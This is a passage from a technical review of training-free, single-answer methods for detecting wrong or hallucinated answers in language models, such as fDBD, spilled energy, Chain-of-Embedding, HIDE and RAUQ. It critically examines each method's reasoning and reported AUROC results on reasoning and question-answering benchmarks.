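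| Alternatives counted (k) | AUROC on CSQA (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 68.64 |
| 10 | 68.76 |
| 100 | 69.18 |
| 1,000 | 69.24 |
| 10,000 | 68.87 |
| 100,000 | 68.26 |
| All | 68.15 |

The best setting is only about 1.1 points above the worst, and with 1,221 questions, differences this small could easily change on another set. Moving the chosen k up or down by 20% mattered even less, changing the AUROC by less than 0.15 points on CSQA and two mathematics datasets.

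With only one rival (k = 1), the result is 68.64%, so almost all of the useful signal is in the gap between the two highest logits. This gap can be computed without hidden states, because it equals the difference between the two log probabilities. fDBD also divides the gap by the distance between the weight vectors and by the length of the hidden state. Liu and colleagues did not compare fDBD with the plain gap, so it is unclear how much these divisions contribute.

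The logit gap may work better than perplexity because it keeps growing as the model becomes more certain. Suppose only two tokens have any significant probability. Raising the top token's probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers its negative log-probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, which barely changes the perplexity of an answer, but it doubles the logit gap from 4.6 to 9.2. The average gap can therefore distinguish fairly confident reasoning from very confident reasoning, while perplexity mostly reflects the few tokens where the model was less certain.

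### Averaging over the answer, with and without sampling

Liu and colleagues average NCI and fDBD over all the tokens in an answer, so a single wrong token in a 100-token answer gets 1% of the weight. The average can still be informative if uncertainty is spread over many tokens, but it can miss a single mistake in otherwise confident reasoning.

Sampling raises another problem, because both scores refer to the token with the highest logit and the program may draw a different one. One word could have nearly all the probability, giving a confident score, while the program draws an unlikely alternative. Liu and colleagues expected the scores to recover within a few steps, since an unlikely word tends to make the model's next predictions less certain. They ran the CSQA test five times at each of four temperatures, with fDBD using all alternatives. The figures are average AUROC percentages.

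| Temperature | Perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.5 | 67.1 | 69.3 |
| 0.5 | 62.1 | 66.0 | 68.2 |
| 0.8 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 69.1 |
| 1.0 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 69.2 |

Sampling did no visible harm, since a version of NCI that uses the weight vector of the token drawn always performed within about 0.2 points of the standard version. This fits the idea that the scores recover, but it would also happen if sampling rarely picked anything but the top token. Liu and colleagues did not follow the scores step by step after an unlikely draw, which would distinguish the two explanations.

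All of these ablations used the same 3-billion-parameter model, and all but the test of small changes in k used only CSQA. The two scores also did well against other single-sample methods on mathematics problems and on larger models, but those tests do not show whether each adaptation helps there.

### Energy in language models

The energy score needs no training mean or weight vectors, so it is easier to apply to text than NCI or fDBD. It does need raw logits, but commercial interfaces usually return log-probabilities instead. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) computes energies from a language model's logits but combines them with a grouping of answers by meaning, so it needs several answers.

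Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, test two scores that need only a single answer. One is the ordinary energy score at each step, which they call marginal energy. The other is a new score that compares neighbouring steps.

Their derivation starts from the chain rule. The probability of a token, given the earlier text, is

p(text including the token) / p(text before the token)

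Softmax also computes this probability as a fraction, with the exponential of the token's logit on top and the sum of all the exponentials below. Minut and colleagues match the two fractions part by part. At step i, the logit of the chosen token then represents the text up to and including that token. At step i + 1 the same text is the "text before", so the sum of exponentials represents it. The model has measured one quantity twice, and the spilled energy is the difference:

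spilled energy = logit of the token at step i − log Σ exp(logits at step i + 1)

If the token "Rome" has a logit of 20 and the logarithm of the next sum is 23, the two measurements differ by 3. The paper's definition in terms of energies gives +3, but its version in logits, shown here, gives −3. Anyone who implements the score has to check whether higher or lower scores indicate an error, because the wrong choice turns an AUROC of 75% into 25%.

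Minut and colleagues argue that the difference should be zero in a model that represents language correctly, although nothing in training enforces this. The argument has a serious gap, because adding 10 to every logit at a step leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the spilled energy by 10. A model with perfect probabilities could therefore have any amount of spilled energy. The chain rule constrains only the probabilities, and the argument also assumes that the fractions match part by part. Whether spilled energy detects errors therefore has to be tested experimentally.

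### Tests of spilled energy

In the first experiment, Minut and colleagues used sums of 13-digit numbers and made wrong answers by adding a random amount to the correct result, from 1 to 10 in the hardest condition and from 1,000 to 10,000 in the easiest. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, spilled energy separated right from wrong answers well and did better than the plain logit on the hardest errors. But the models had not made these mistakes themselves. A planted digit is often one the model would not have generated, which makes it easier to detect than an error to which the model assigns a high probability.

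The main experiment used the models' own answers on nine datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and pronoun puzzles. The researchers scored only the tokens that state the final answer, such as "Rome" when the model answered in a full sentence. If the final answer had several tokens, they took the lowest (min) or highest (max) value. The figures are AUROC percentages averaged over the datasets.

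| Model | Logit, max | Energy, min | Energy, max | Spilled energy, min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 54.6 | 62.9 | 65.7 | 73.2 |
| Mistral | 49.5 | 77.2 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Instruct | 63.4 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 77.5 |

Spilled energy had the highest average of these scores on three of the four models in the table. It also reached 75.9% on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and 68.7% on a 1-billion-parameter one. Trained probes from earlier work averaged 63.7% over the same four models, mostly on datasets other than the one they were trained on.

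The comparison with the plain logit is weaker than it looks because the paper's main results report the logit score using only the highest value. An appendix also reports it using the lowest value for the base Llama model, where the logit reaches 72.6%, compared with 68.7% for spilled energy. The choice between the highest and lowest value therefore matters as much as the choice of score.

The choice between min and max also seems to affect the direction of the ranking, not just which token is used. On the film reviews, the min and max results for ordinary energy add up to exactly 100% for each of the four models, for instance 14.37% and 85.63%. This would happen if most answers were a single token, so that the lowest and highest values were the same, and the two versions ranked the answers in opposite directions. Neither direction works on every task. With Mistral Instruct, the max version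 scored 81% on film reviews but 18% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Someone without labelled answers would not know which version to use.

Spilled energy is steadier, but its accuracy also depends heavily on the task. With Llama 3 Instruct, it reached 87% on TriviaQA and 89% on questions about films, but only 66% on mathematics. On Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, it ranged from 48% to 55% across the four models, which is close to guessing. With the base Llama model, it reached 99.97% on MNLI. A score that close to perfect may reflect which of the few possible labels the model chose more than how uncertain it was.

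The method depends on finding the answer tokens. Spilled energy is often high at punctuation and at the beginning of a sentence, where many continuations are reasonable, so scoring every token causes false alarms. Minut and colleagues report that restricting the score to the answer improved its average by 24.06, to 73.3%. Without the restriction, the average was about 49%, no better than guessing, if that gain is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is a relative increase.

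For tasks with a fixed set of labels, a simple text search finds the answer. For open-ended questions, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to extract it, with up to five retries, and excluded cases where this failed. Extraction worked for 87% to 94% of answers on the six datasets with reported success rates. Spilled energy is still training-free and needs only one answer to the question, but for open-ended text it also needs another model call. NCI and fDBD do not need this extra call.

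## What do hidden states and attention add?

The scores described so far use only the probabilities the model assigns at the end of its computation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, and the hidden states and attention weights in the earlier layers might contain signs of a wrong answer that the final probabilities don't show.

Several detectors look for such traces, and all of them need white-box access. The explanations of why they work need careful checking. A model produces thousands of intermediate numbers per token, so it is easy to find a pattern that separates right from wrong answers on one dataset and then come up with a plausible explanation for it.

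### How the hidden state moves between layers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, treat the sequence of hidden states as a path. At each layer, their method averages the hidden states of all the tokens in the answer. This gives one point per layer, from h(0), before the first layer, to h(L), after the last. It then measures two things about each step:

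distance(l) = |h(l+1) − h(l)|

angle(l) = the angle between h(l) and h(l+1), seen from the origin

The CoE-R score compares each step with the path as a whole:

CoE-R = average over l of [distance(l) / |h(L) − h(0)| − angle(l) / angle between h(0) and h(L)]

A higher CoE-R score means the answer is more likely to be right. If the endpoints and angles are the same, a longer path through the layers gives a higher score. Suppose the hidden state in a two-layer model starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0, 2). If it passes through (1, 1), the two steps have lengths of 1 and 1.41, and CoE-R is 0.04. If it passes through (3, 3), the angles are the same but the steps have lengths of 3.61 and 3.16, and CoE-R is 1.01.

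A second version, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow whose length is distance(l) and whose direction is angle(l). It averages the arrows and takes the length of the result:

CoE-C = |average over l of distance(l) × exp(i × angle(l))|

CoE-C penalises uneven angles rather than large ones, although Wang and colleagues present it as a more stable way to reward long steps and penalise large angles. Adding the same angle to every step only rotates the average arrow, so the score doesn't change. For example, two steps of length 1 give a score of 1 whether both angles are 10° or both are 60°, but 0.91 if one is 10° and the other 60°. The score depends mostly on distance. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, distance alone came within 1.6 points of CoE-C's AUROC in all four subject areas tested.

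Those tests covered reasoning as well as knowledge. The researchers used seven models, five with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two with 70 to 72 billion, and had them write out their steps. On two sets of mathematics problems, CoE-C averaged an AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 66.1% for entropy, the best of the other methods.

The explanation is an analogy with human thinking. Psychologists distinguish quick, intuitive thought from slow, deliberate thought, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a winding path through the layers corresponds to deliberation. Their evidence is that, on four datasets, Qwen2 7B's right answers had longer steps and smaller angles than its wrong ones. This supports using distance as a score, but it does not test the analogy. Every token passes through the same number of layers, so a longer path means bigger changes per layer, not more steps of thought.

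The researchers used the same comparison to choose which direction to reward, and the comparison required knowing which answers were right. They later evaluated the score on six datasets, including these four. They used no classifier, so the method is still training-free, but the results from the other six models are a fairer test than those from Qwen2 7B.

### Spread within a layer

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, argue that averaging over every token hides useful differences, because some tokens matter more than others. Their score has two parts:

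- **Dispersion** is the average distance between the hidden states of the answer's tokens and their common centre. The method computes it at each layer and averages over the layers.
- **Drift** is the average distance that the hidden state moves from one layer to the next, as in Chain-of-Embedding, but it uses only the tokens that receive the most attention.

The method puts both parts on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them. A low score indicates a likely error. The method uses no classifier or labels, so it is training-free. However, putting a distance on that scale requires knowing its range, and a user scoring a single new answer would have to get that range from earlier answers.

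On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, D2HScore had AUROCs of 62% to 74% across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 11 points above perplexity. On TheoremQA, which requires university-level theorems, its AUROCs were 63% to 76%, 7 to 26 points above perplexity.

Ding and colleagues explain low dispersion as a collapse in meaning, in which the tokens of a hallucinated answer become too alike. They illustrate this with plots of right and wrong answers, but they do not change a model's dispersion to see whether its accuracy changes. Repetition could also explain the pattern, and more simply. The researchers cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and a model that repeats itself until it reaches the limit would produce similar hidden states and no final answer. The largest gain came on TheoremQA with a version of Qwen trained to reason at length, where such failures seem most likely.

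In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) also score how hidden states change across layers. They report better results than existing methods on several question-answering datasets and on models of different sizes. They describe the method in their abstract as sampling-free, meaning it needs no extra answers. A sampling-free method can still contain trained parts, so this description doesn't establish that the method is training-free like Chain-of-Embedding and D2HScore.

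### HIDE: dependence between question and answer

HIDE, by Chatterjee and colleagues, assumes that the hidden states of a hallucinated answer are less closely related to those of the prompt than a sound answer's are. It measures this relationship with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a general test of whether two quantities are related.

Suppose HSIC is computed on four pairs of items, (x1, y1) to (x4, y4). If x1 resembles x2 and x3 resembles x4, HSIC is high when y1 also resembles y2 and y3 also resembles y4. It is near zero when similarity among the x items does not predict similarity among the y items. Unlike an ordinary correlation, HSIC can detect nonlinear relationships.

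The calculation starts with two tables of similarities. For n pairs, table K holds the similarity between every two x items and table M does the same for the y items. HIDE defines similarity as

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ |x − x′|²)

which is 1 for identical hidden states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting γ controls how fast it falls. The standard estimate is then

HSIC = trace(K C M C) / (n − 1)²

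Here C is a matrix that subtracts averages, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. With unlimited data and this kind of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the two quantities are independent.

HSIC needs paired samples, but the tokens of a prompt and an answer do not come in pairs. HIDE therefore uses KeyBERT to extract up to 20 keywords from each and matches them by rank. In one example, the question asks which college the Bruins belong to, and the model answers "The University of California, Los Angeles". HIDE pairs "UCLA" with "University", "rivalry" with "Angeles" and "southern" with "California". There is no obvious reason why "UCLA" and "rivalry" should resemble each other as much as "University" and "Angeles" do, even in a perfect answer.

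The researchers also changed the formula, since an unbiased version of HSIC needs at least four pairs and many answers are shorter. Their score is

HIDE = (1/n²) × [trace(K₀M₀) + S(K₀) S(M₀) / n² − (2/n) S(K₀M₀)]

K₀ and M₀ are the similarity tables with zeros on the diagonal, and S adds up all the entries of a table. A low score indicates a likely hallucination.

### How accurate HIDE is, and what it may be measuring

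The tests used six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets supplied a passage with each question, and the other two tested general knowledge. All four call for short answers, so the study provides no evidence about mathematics or other multi-step reasoning.

Chatterjee and colleagues report that HIDE improved AUROC by an average of about 29%, in relative terms, over the best other single-pass method. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B model, for example, HIDE averaged 73.6% and perplexity 56.7%, a difference of 17 points. The only other single-pass methods in the comparison were perplexity and energy, weak baselines that both often scored below 50%. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B model, however, energy did better than HIDE, averaging 76.7% against 73.2%.

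There is also reason to doubt that the score measures dependence at all. If γ is very small, every similarity is close to 1, whatever the tokens are. The three terms in the brackets then become n(n − 1), (n − 1)² and −2(n − 1)², and the whole formula reduces to

HIDE ≈ (n − 1) / n²

The reduced formula depends only on n, the number of tokens selected, which for a short answer is roughly the answer's length. The six worked examples in the paper's appendix, all from Llama 3 8B, match the formula to within about 0.001.

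| Model's answer | Tokens used (n) | (n − 1)/n² | Published HIDE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence about non-citizens | 19 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| A sentence naming Jonathan Gilbert | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Ross Bagdasarian, Sr. (with further text) | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| The University of California, Los Angeles | 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| The Nikkei | 4 | 0.188 | 0.187 |
| Heath Ledger | 2 | 0.250 | 0.249 |

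The three short answers are right, and the three long ones do not match the reference answer. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.12. Under the reduced formula, this threshold flags every answer from which HIDE selects eight or more tokens. It also flags every one-token answer, because those always score zero.

Other results in the paper fit this reading. The standard HSIC estimate is exactly zero when all similarities are equal, and on the same Llama model it never rose above 0.00000000003. HIDE's AUROC barely changed when the researchers took the hidden states from a different layer or varied γ from a billionth to a thousandth. A score based on token counts would be just as stable, though the researchers interpret the stability as a sign that the dependence exists throughout the network.

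Length can predict correctness on these datasets because the reference answers are short. The researchers counted an answer as right if its wording or meaning was close enough to the reference, and a long sentence is less likely to pass than a two-word reply. Six examples are too few to prove that length explains all of HIDE's advantage, but the researchers did not compare HIDE with a simple token count. Without that comparison, HIDE's AUROC is weak evidence that the hidden states for the prompt and the answer are less closely related when the model hallucinates.

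HIDE's known failures are easier to interpret. With the base Llama 3.2 3B model, it reached only 58.4% on TriviaQA, where many answers are a single word. For example, "Greece" is the right answer to one question but scores zero because it is one token long. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend perplexity for such answers instead.

### RAUQ: attention to the previous token

Each layer of a language model usually contains dozens of attention heads. When the model processes a token, each head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and those before it. Some heads consistently give a large share to the previous token.

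In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) noticed that this share can drop when the model makes a mistake. They asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII. The right answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". One head in layer 29 had given high weight to the previous token throughout the sentence, but that weight fell sharply at "falcon".

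Their method, RAUQ, combines this signal with token probabilities:

1. In each layer, find the head that gives the most weight to the previous token, on average over the answer.
2. Set the confidence of the first token to its probability: c(1) = p(1).
3. For each later token, compute c(i) = α × p(i) + (1 − α) × a(i) × c(i−1), where a(i) is the chosen head's weight on the previous token.
4. Average −log c(i) over the answer to get a score for the layer.
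5. Take the highest score among the layers in the middle third of the model.

When the setting α is 1, the score ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. Lower values give more weight to attention and to the model's confidence in earlier tokens, so low confidence in one token carries over to the next. This is meant to catch answers in which the model gives a name with low confidence and then continues with high confidence as if the name were right.

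Suppose an answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and α is 0.2. If the head's attention weight on the previous token is 0.8 each time, the confidences are 0.90, 0.76 and 0.66, and the layer's score is 0.26. If the weight falls to 0.1 at the third token, that token's confidence drops to 0.24 and the score rises to 0.60, while perplexity stays the same.

Confidence also falls over the first few tokens when nothing goes wrong. With a steady weight of 0.8, it would settle at 0.5, and the score of a very long answer would approach 0.69. A long, steady answer can therefore look riskier than the three-token example with a sudden drop.

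### How much attention contributes

The main tests used four base models, which had no further training to follow instructions. Seven of the twelve datasets were for question answering, three for summarisation and two for translation. Only GSM8K required written mathematical reasoning. The figures are prediction-rejection ratios, calculated over rejection rates up to 50%.

| Model | Perplexity, 12 datasets | RAUQ, 12 datasets | Sequence probability, GSM8K | Perplexity, GSM8K | RAUQ, GSM8K |
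|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.370 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.303 | 0.323 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.268 | 0.456 | 0.458 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.385 | 0.422 | 0.310 | 0.256 | 0.283 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.326 | 0.351 | 0.364 | 0.307 | 0.344 |

RAUQ had the highest average of all the methods tested on each of these models. But much of its lead over perplexity comes from SciQ, a set of short science questions on which perplexity did unusually badly. Without SciQ, the average gain is about 0.02 on Llama and Gemma, with no gain on Qwen or Falcon. On GSM8K, RAUQ did slightly better than perplexity on all four models, but plain sequence probability did better than RAUQ on Gemma and Falcon.

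Attention has even less influence in the version for instruction-tuned models, which are the kind most people use. This version replaces token probability with an entropy-based measure and sets α to 0.9, which leaves a weight of 0.1 for attention and earlier tokens. Across two such models, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, RAUQ averaged 0.379, compared with 0.365 for mean token entropy.

### Does attention really drop at mistakes?

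Vazhentsev and colleagues propose that a well-grounded word follows from the words just before it, whereas a hallucinating model relies on general patterns in what usually comes next, and its attention moves away from the immediate context.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the chosen attention head gave more weight to the previous token in right answers than in wrong ones. The difference was smaller for the token two places back and close to zero beyond that. Averaging over all heads almost erased the difference. Removing parts of the formula lowered the average score on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.413 to 0.388 without the carry-over from earlier tokens, and to 0.330 without attention.

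These results show that the attention term is useful, but two further experiments weaken the explanation. If the important event is a sudden drop, measuring the drop directly should work at least as well as using the raw weight. When the researchers tried this by subtracting the head's average over the previous five tokens, the overall score fell from 0.413 to 0.366. Over half of that loss came from one set of news summaries, for which the paper's results are inconsistent. Unmodified RAUQ scores 0.452 on it in this comparison but 0.157 and 0.189 in two others. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.41 for the raw weight and 0.39 for the drop, so measuring the drop still brought no improvement.

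In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the attention weights with integrated gradients, a different way to estimate how much each part of a network contributes to its output. The average score over seven datasets hardly changed, from 0.444 to 0.440. They present this as a good sign for using RAUQ on models without ordinary attention. The result also means that RAUQ's accuracy is not evidence that attention to the previous token plays a special role.

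Word position could also explain part of the pattern. A head that attends to the previous token may give it more weight in the middle of a long word or set phrase than at the start of a name. Factual mistakes often begin with a name or another content word. Comparing "falcon" with "gloves" at the same point in the same sentence would separate the two explanations.

### Settings without labels

Each of these training-free methods still has settings to choose.

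For Chain-of-Embedding, the main choice is between two versions of the score, CoE-R and CoE-C. This choice can matter a great deal. On mathematics with Qwen1.5 7B, CoE-R had an AUROC of 38% and CoE-C had 77%. D2HScore has a setting for the share of tokens treated as important. On TheoremQA with Qwen1.5 7B, 40% and 50% worked best, and using only the top 10% did worse. The D2HScore paper's main text ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the last token, but its pseudocode averages the attention they receive from all tokens.

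HIDE requires choosing a layer, a number of tokens, a similarity function and a value for γ. The researchers fixed the middle layer and 20 tokens in advance. On Llama 3 8B, most similarity functions gave similar results, but a polynomial one did much worse. Accuracy also fell quickly when γ was 0.1 or more.

RAUQ leaves the fewest decisions to the user. It picks its heads by a fixed rule, which chose the same head in layers 12 and 13 of Llama 3.1 8B for every input in both a translation dataset and a set of conversational questions. Choosing one head per layer using 100 validation examples per task gave an average of 0.394, compared with 0.395 for the automatic rule. Using all the layers instead of the middle third made almost no difference. Setting α did require data. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose its value using Llama 3.1 8B on a small set of examples from outside the test datasets, then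 applied it to the other base models.

### Attention divergence: a lightweight method that needs training

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) describes a single-pass method and calls it lightweight. However, the method is a trained detector because it fits a weight to every attention head, which is very different from choosing one number on a small sample.

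The signal itself needs no training. For each head and each generated token, the method measures how far the attention weights are from an even spread over the T tokens available:

divergence = log T − H

Here H is the entropy of the attention weights. The divergence is 0 if the head spreads its weight evenly, and log T if it puts all its weight on one token. Averaging the divergence over the answer gives one number per head. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so every answer yields 672 numbers.

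A logistic regression then multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability that the answer is right. Training sets the weights using answers already marked right or wrong, and a penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.

The results are strong for such a simple classifier. On three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, its AUROC was 84% to 85% on TriviaQA and 78% to 80% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On GSM8K, its AUROC was 77% with Llama, 79% with Mistral and 95% with Qwen. Each test used training and test answers from the same dataset. Van Dijk also checked whether length could explain the TriviaQA result with Llama, and found that neither prompt length nor answer length predicted correctness well.

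The regression uses labelled answers to learn whether spread-out or concentrated attention in each head indicates hallucination, so it does more than combine signals already in the attention weights, which is how Van Dijk describes it. The theory does not predict which pattern to expect. Spread-out attention could mean that the model does not know where to look, but the paper also suggests that a hallucinating model may concentrate on misleading tokens.

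The heads that the regression selects also vary, with none common to all four datasets or to all three model families. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights and refitting the regression raised the AUROC on TriviaQA slightly, from 85.8% to 87.2%, so those heads are not essential. Many heads seem to carry overlapping information, so their weights are weak evidence of how a hallucination arises, and van Dijk does not claim a causal link.

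Some of that information is present before the answer begins. On TriviaQA, the method had an AUROC of 76.7% using only attention within the prompt, compared with 87.1% using only the answer. It may therefore be partly detecting hard or unclear questions rather than errors that arise while the model is answering.

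## How accurate are these detectors on reasoning tasks?

Liu and colleagues tested NCI and fDBD mainly on questions that take a few written steps of reasoning: 1,221 everyday multiple-choice questions from CSQA, 1,319 math word problems from GSM8K and 254 multiple-choice math problems from AQuA. Each prompt included worked examples that spelled out the intermediate steps (few-shot chain-of-thought prompting). The model answered by greedy decoding, and a program compared its final letter or number with the reference, so a solution with a faulty step still counted as correct if the final answer matched.

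The chains of reasoning were short. The model's solution to one GSM8K problem, about how much a woman earns from selling duck eggs, is five short sentences. Current reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, often write thousands of tokens.

### Results on three datasets

The main tests used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). All the methods in the table are training-free and require only one answer per question. The figures are AUROC percentages.

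| Method | Llama, CSQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AQuA | Qwen, CSQA | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.23 | 69.63 | 72.85 | 61.94 | 71.54 | 71.66 |
| Sequence probability | 61.63 | 70.88 | 69.07 | 64.91 | 73.29 | 73.37 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.01 | 73.90 | 66.02 | 49.90 | 50.00 | 50.83 |
| P(True) | 47.73 | 51.02 | 39.38 | 68.01 | 70.31 | 72.86 |
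| CoE-R | 47.06 | 50.12 | 45.55 | 62.75 | 75.13 | 72.13 |
| CoE-C | 58.82 | 60.69 | 62.56 | 66.89 | 75.50 | 72.04 |
| NCI | 66.07 | 76.32 | 74.41 | 71.60 | 75.83 | 78.19 |
| fDBD, all alternatives | 68.15 | 75.59 | 75.80 | 71.50 | 77.19 | 77.08 |
| fDBD, selected k | 69.24 | 76.36 | 76.20 | 72.47 | 77.19 | 78.22 |

fDBD with a selected k has the highest AUROC in every column, though it ties with the all-alternatives version on GSM8K with Qwen, where the selected setting was to use them all. Its lead over perplexity ranges from 3 to 11 points. Its lead over the best older method in each column is smaller, between 1.7 and 4.5 points.

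Liu and colleagues describe this as strong accuracy, which is fair compared with the other untrained scores. But at an AUROC of 76%, the detector still ranks about one in four pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order, and about three in ten on CSQA. The study did not include a trained detector, so it does not show how much accuracy users lose by avoiding training.

Choosing k with labelled questions added at most 1.1 points over using all the alternatives, so fDBD's advantage does not depend on those labels.

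### The ranking of older methods changes with the model

The older methods are much less consistent across models. On GSM8K, CoE-R is no better than guessing with Llama but reaches 75% with Qwen. P(True), which ranked Llama's AQuA answers in the wrong order, reaches 73% on the same dataset with Qwen. Testing these methods only on Qwen would not have revealed that they fail on Llama.

Maximum softmax probability changes in the opposite direction, but this may be a calculation problem. The method averages token probabilities, so it should capture some of the same information as perplexity. Its AUROC is exactly 50.00%, as it is for several other Qwen models in the paper, which suggests that every answer received the same score, perhaps because of rounding. With Llama, this method came closest to fDBD on CSQA and GSM8K, so a working version might have narrowed the gap on Qwen.

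Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, also found that accuracy depends on the model. They tested self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token distribution is from uniform, averaged over the answer. On GSM8K with greedy decoding, its AUROC was 49% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 57% with a smaller Llama, but 69% to 73% with three Qwen models. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, it was between 55% and 62% with all five models.

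### Larger models and other kinds of model

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on several more models, using fDBD with all alternatives. "Best older score" in the table is the highest score among the other single-sample methods they ran on each model.

| Model | Dataset | Best older score | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | CSQA | 56.74 | 57.76 | 58.94 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | CSQA | 58.94 | 58.87 | 59.59 |
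| Qwen 3 4B | CSQA | 60.21 | 61.92 | 63.90 |
| Qwen 3 8B | CSQA | 60.56 | 66.69 | 66.93 |
| Qwen 3 32B | CSQA | 59.35 | 64.54 | 65.68 |
| Qwen 3 32B | GSM8K | 76.86 | 75.75 | 80.60 |
| Qwen 3 32B | AQuA | 58.21 | 60.28 | 65.37 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | AQuA | 65.40 | 70.09 | 69.60 |
| Mistral 7B | CSQA | 62.34 | 64.91 | 66.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | CSQA | 60.44 | 62.65 | 62.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | TruthfulQA | 63.78 | 68.17 | 67.83 |

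Qwen 3 30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its language head is standard, so NCI and fDBD need no changes. TruthfulQA is the only test here with open-ended answers, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether they were correct.

fDBD beats the older scores in every row, but its accuracy varies a lot. On AQuA it falls from 77% with Qwen 2.5 7B to 65% with Qwen 3 32B. On CSQA with the smallest Qwen 3 model, 59% is not far above guessing. NCI is less dependable and does slightly worse than perplexity on GSM8K with the 32-billion-parameter model. For that model, Liu and colleagues ran only perplexity and two versions of sequence probability as comparisons, to save computation.

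### How much could be chance?

AQuA has only 254 questions. If a model got 40% of them wrong, an AUROC near 76% would have a standard error of about 3 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 82%. On GSM8K, the standard error would be about 1.4 points with the same share of wrong answers, or 2.5 points if only 10% were wrong. Liu and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor the share of wrong answers.

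The difference between two methods' AUROCs is more precise than either AUROC alone, because both methods score the same answers. If a dataset happens to contain mistakes that are easy to spot, both AUROCs rise, and most of that effect cancels out in the difference. If the chance errors in the AUROCs of fDBD and perplexity had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference on AQuA would be about 2 points. With Llama, fDBD led perplexity by 3.4 points, which would be suggestive but not conclusive by itself.

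The consistency of the results is better evidence. In their main tests, Liu and colleagues tried 17 combinations of model and dataset, and fDBD with all alternatives beat every older single-sample method in all of them. These tests overlap, since nine use CSQA and many of the models are related, but luck is still unlikely to explain such a consistent lead. The size of the lead on any one dataset is much less certain.

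No other research group appears to have published a replication of NCI or fDBD on language models. The evidence on newer reasoning models comes from related scores.

### Harder problems and longer reasoning

In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several untrained scores on six reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They used five mathematics datasets, ranging from GSM8K to AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. The figures are AUROC percentages averaged over the models. Mean log-probability ranks answers in the same order as perplexity.

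| Score | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 82.2 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 68.8 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| Self-certainty | 82.6 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 70.0 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| P(True) | 77.3 | 82.2 | 72.0 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

The two scores that use only token probabilities do far better on GSM8K than on the other datasets, where their AUROC is 12 to 27 points lower. Good results on GSM8K, including those for fDBD, are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works on harder mathematics. P(True) does best on average, although it was useless with Liu and colleagues' small Llama model. It also requires asking the model an extra question.

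The logit gap, one of the scores that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, is closer to fDBD. It is the difference between the highest logit and the twentieth highest, averaged over the response, without fDBD's divisions by distance. They used five reasoning models on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered each question about 500 times, and responses averaged about 10,000 tokens.

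The logit gap had an average AUROC of 79.9%, compared with 70.7% for entropy. This supports the idea behind fDBD, since the gap outperformed a probability-based score even in very long reasoning. Beyond about the tenth alternative, it mattered little which one the gap was measured against, much as fDBD was insensitive to k. However, Zhou and colleagues found that most of this accuracy comes from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

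### Hard questions and wrong answers

A model makes more mistakes on hard questions, so a score that rises with difficulty will tend to be higher for wrong answers, even if it contains no information about whether a particular answer is wrong.

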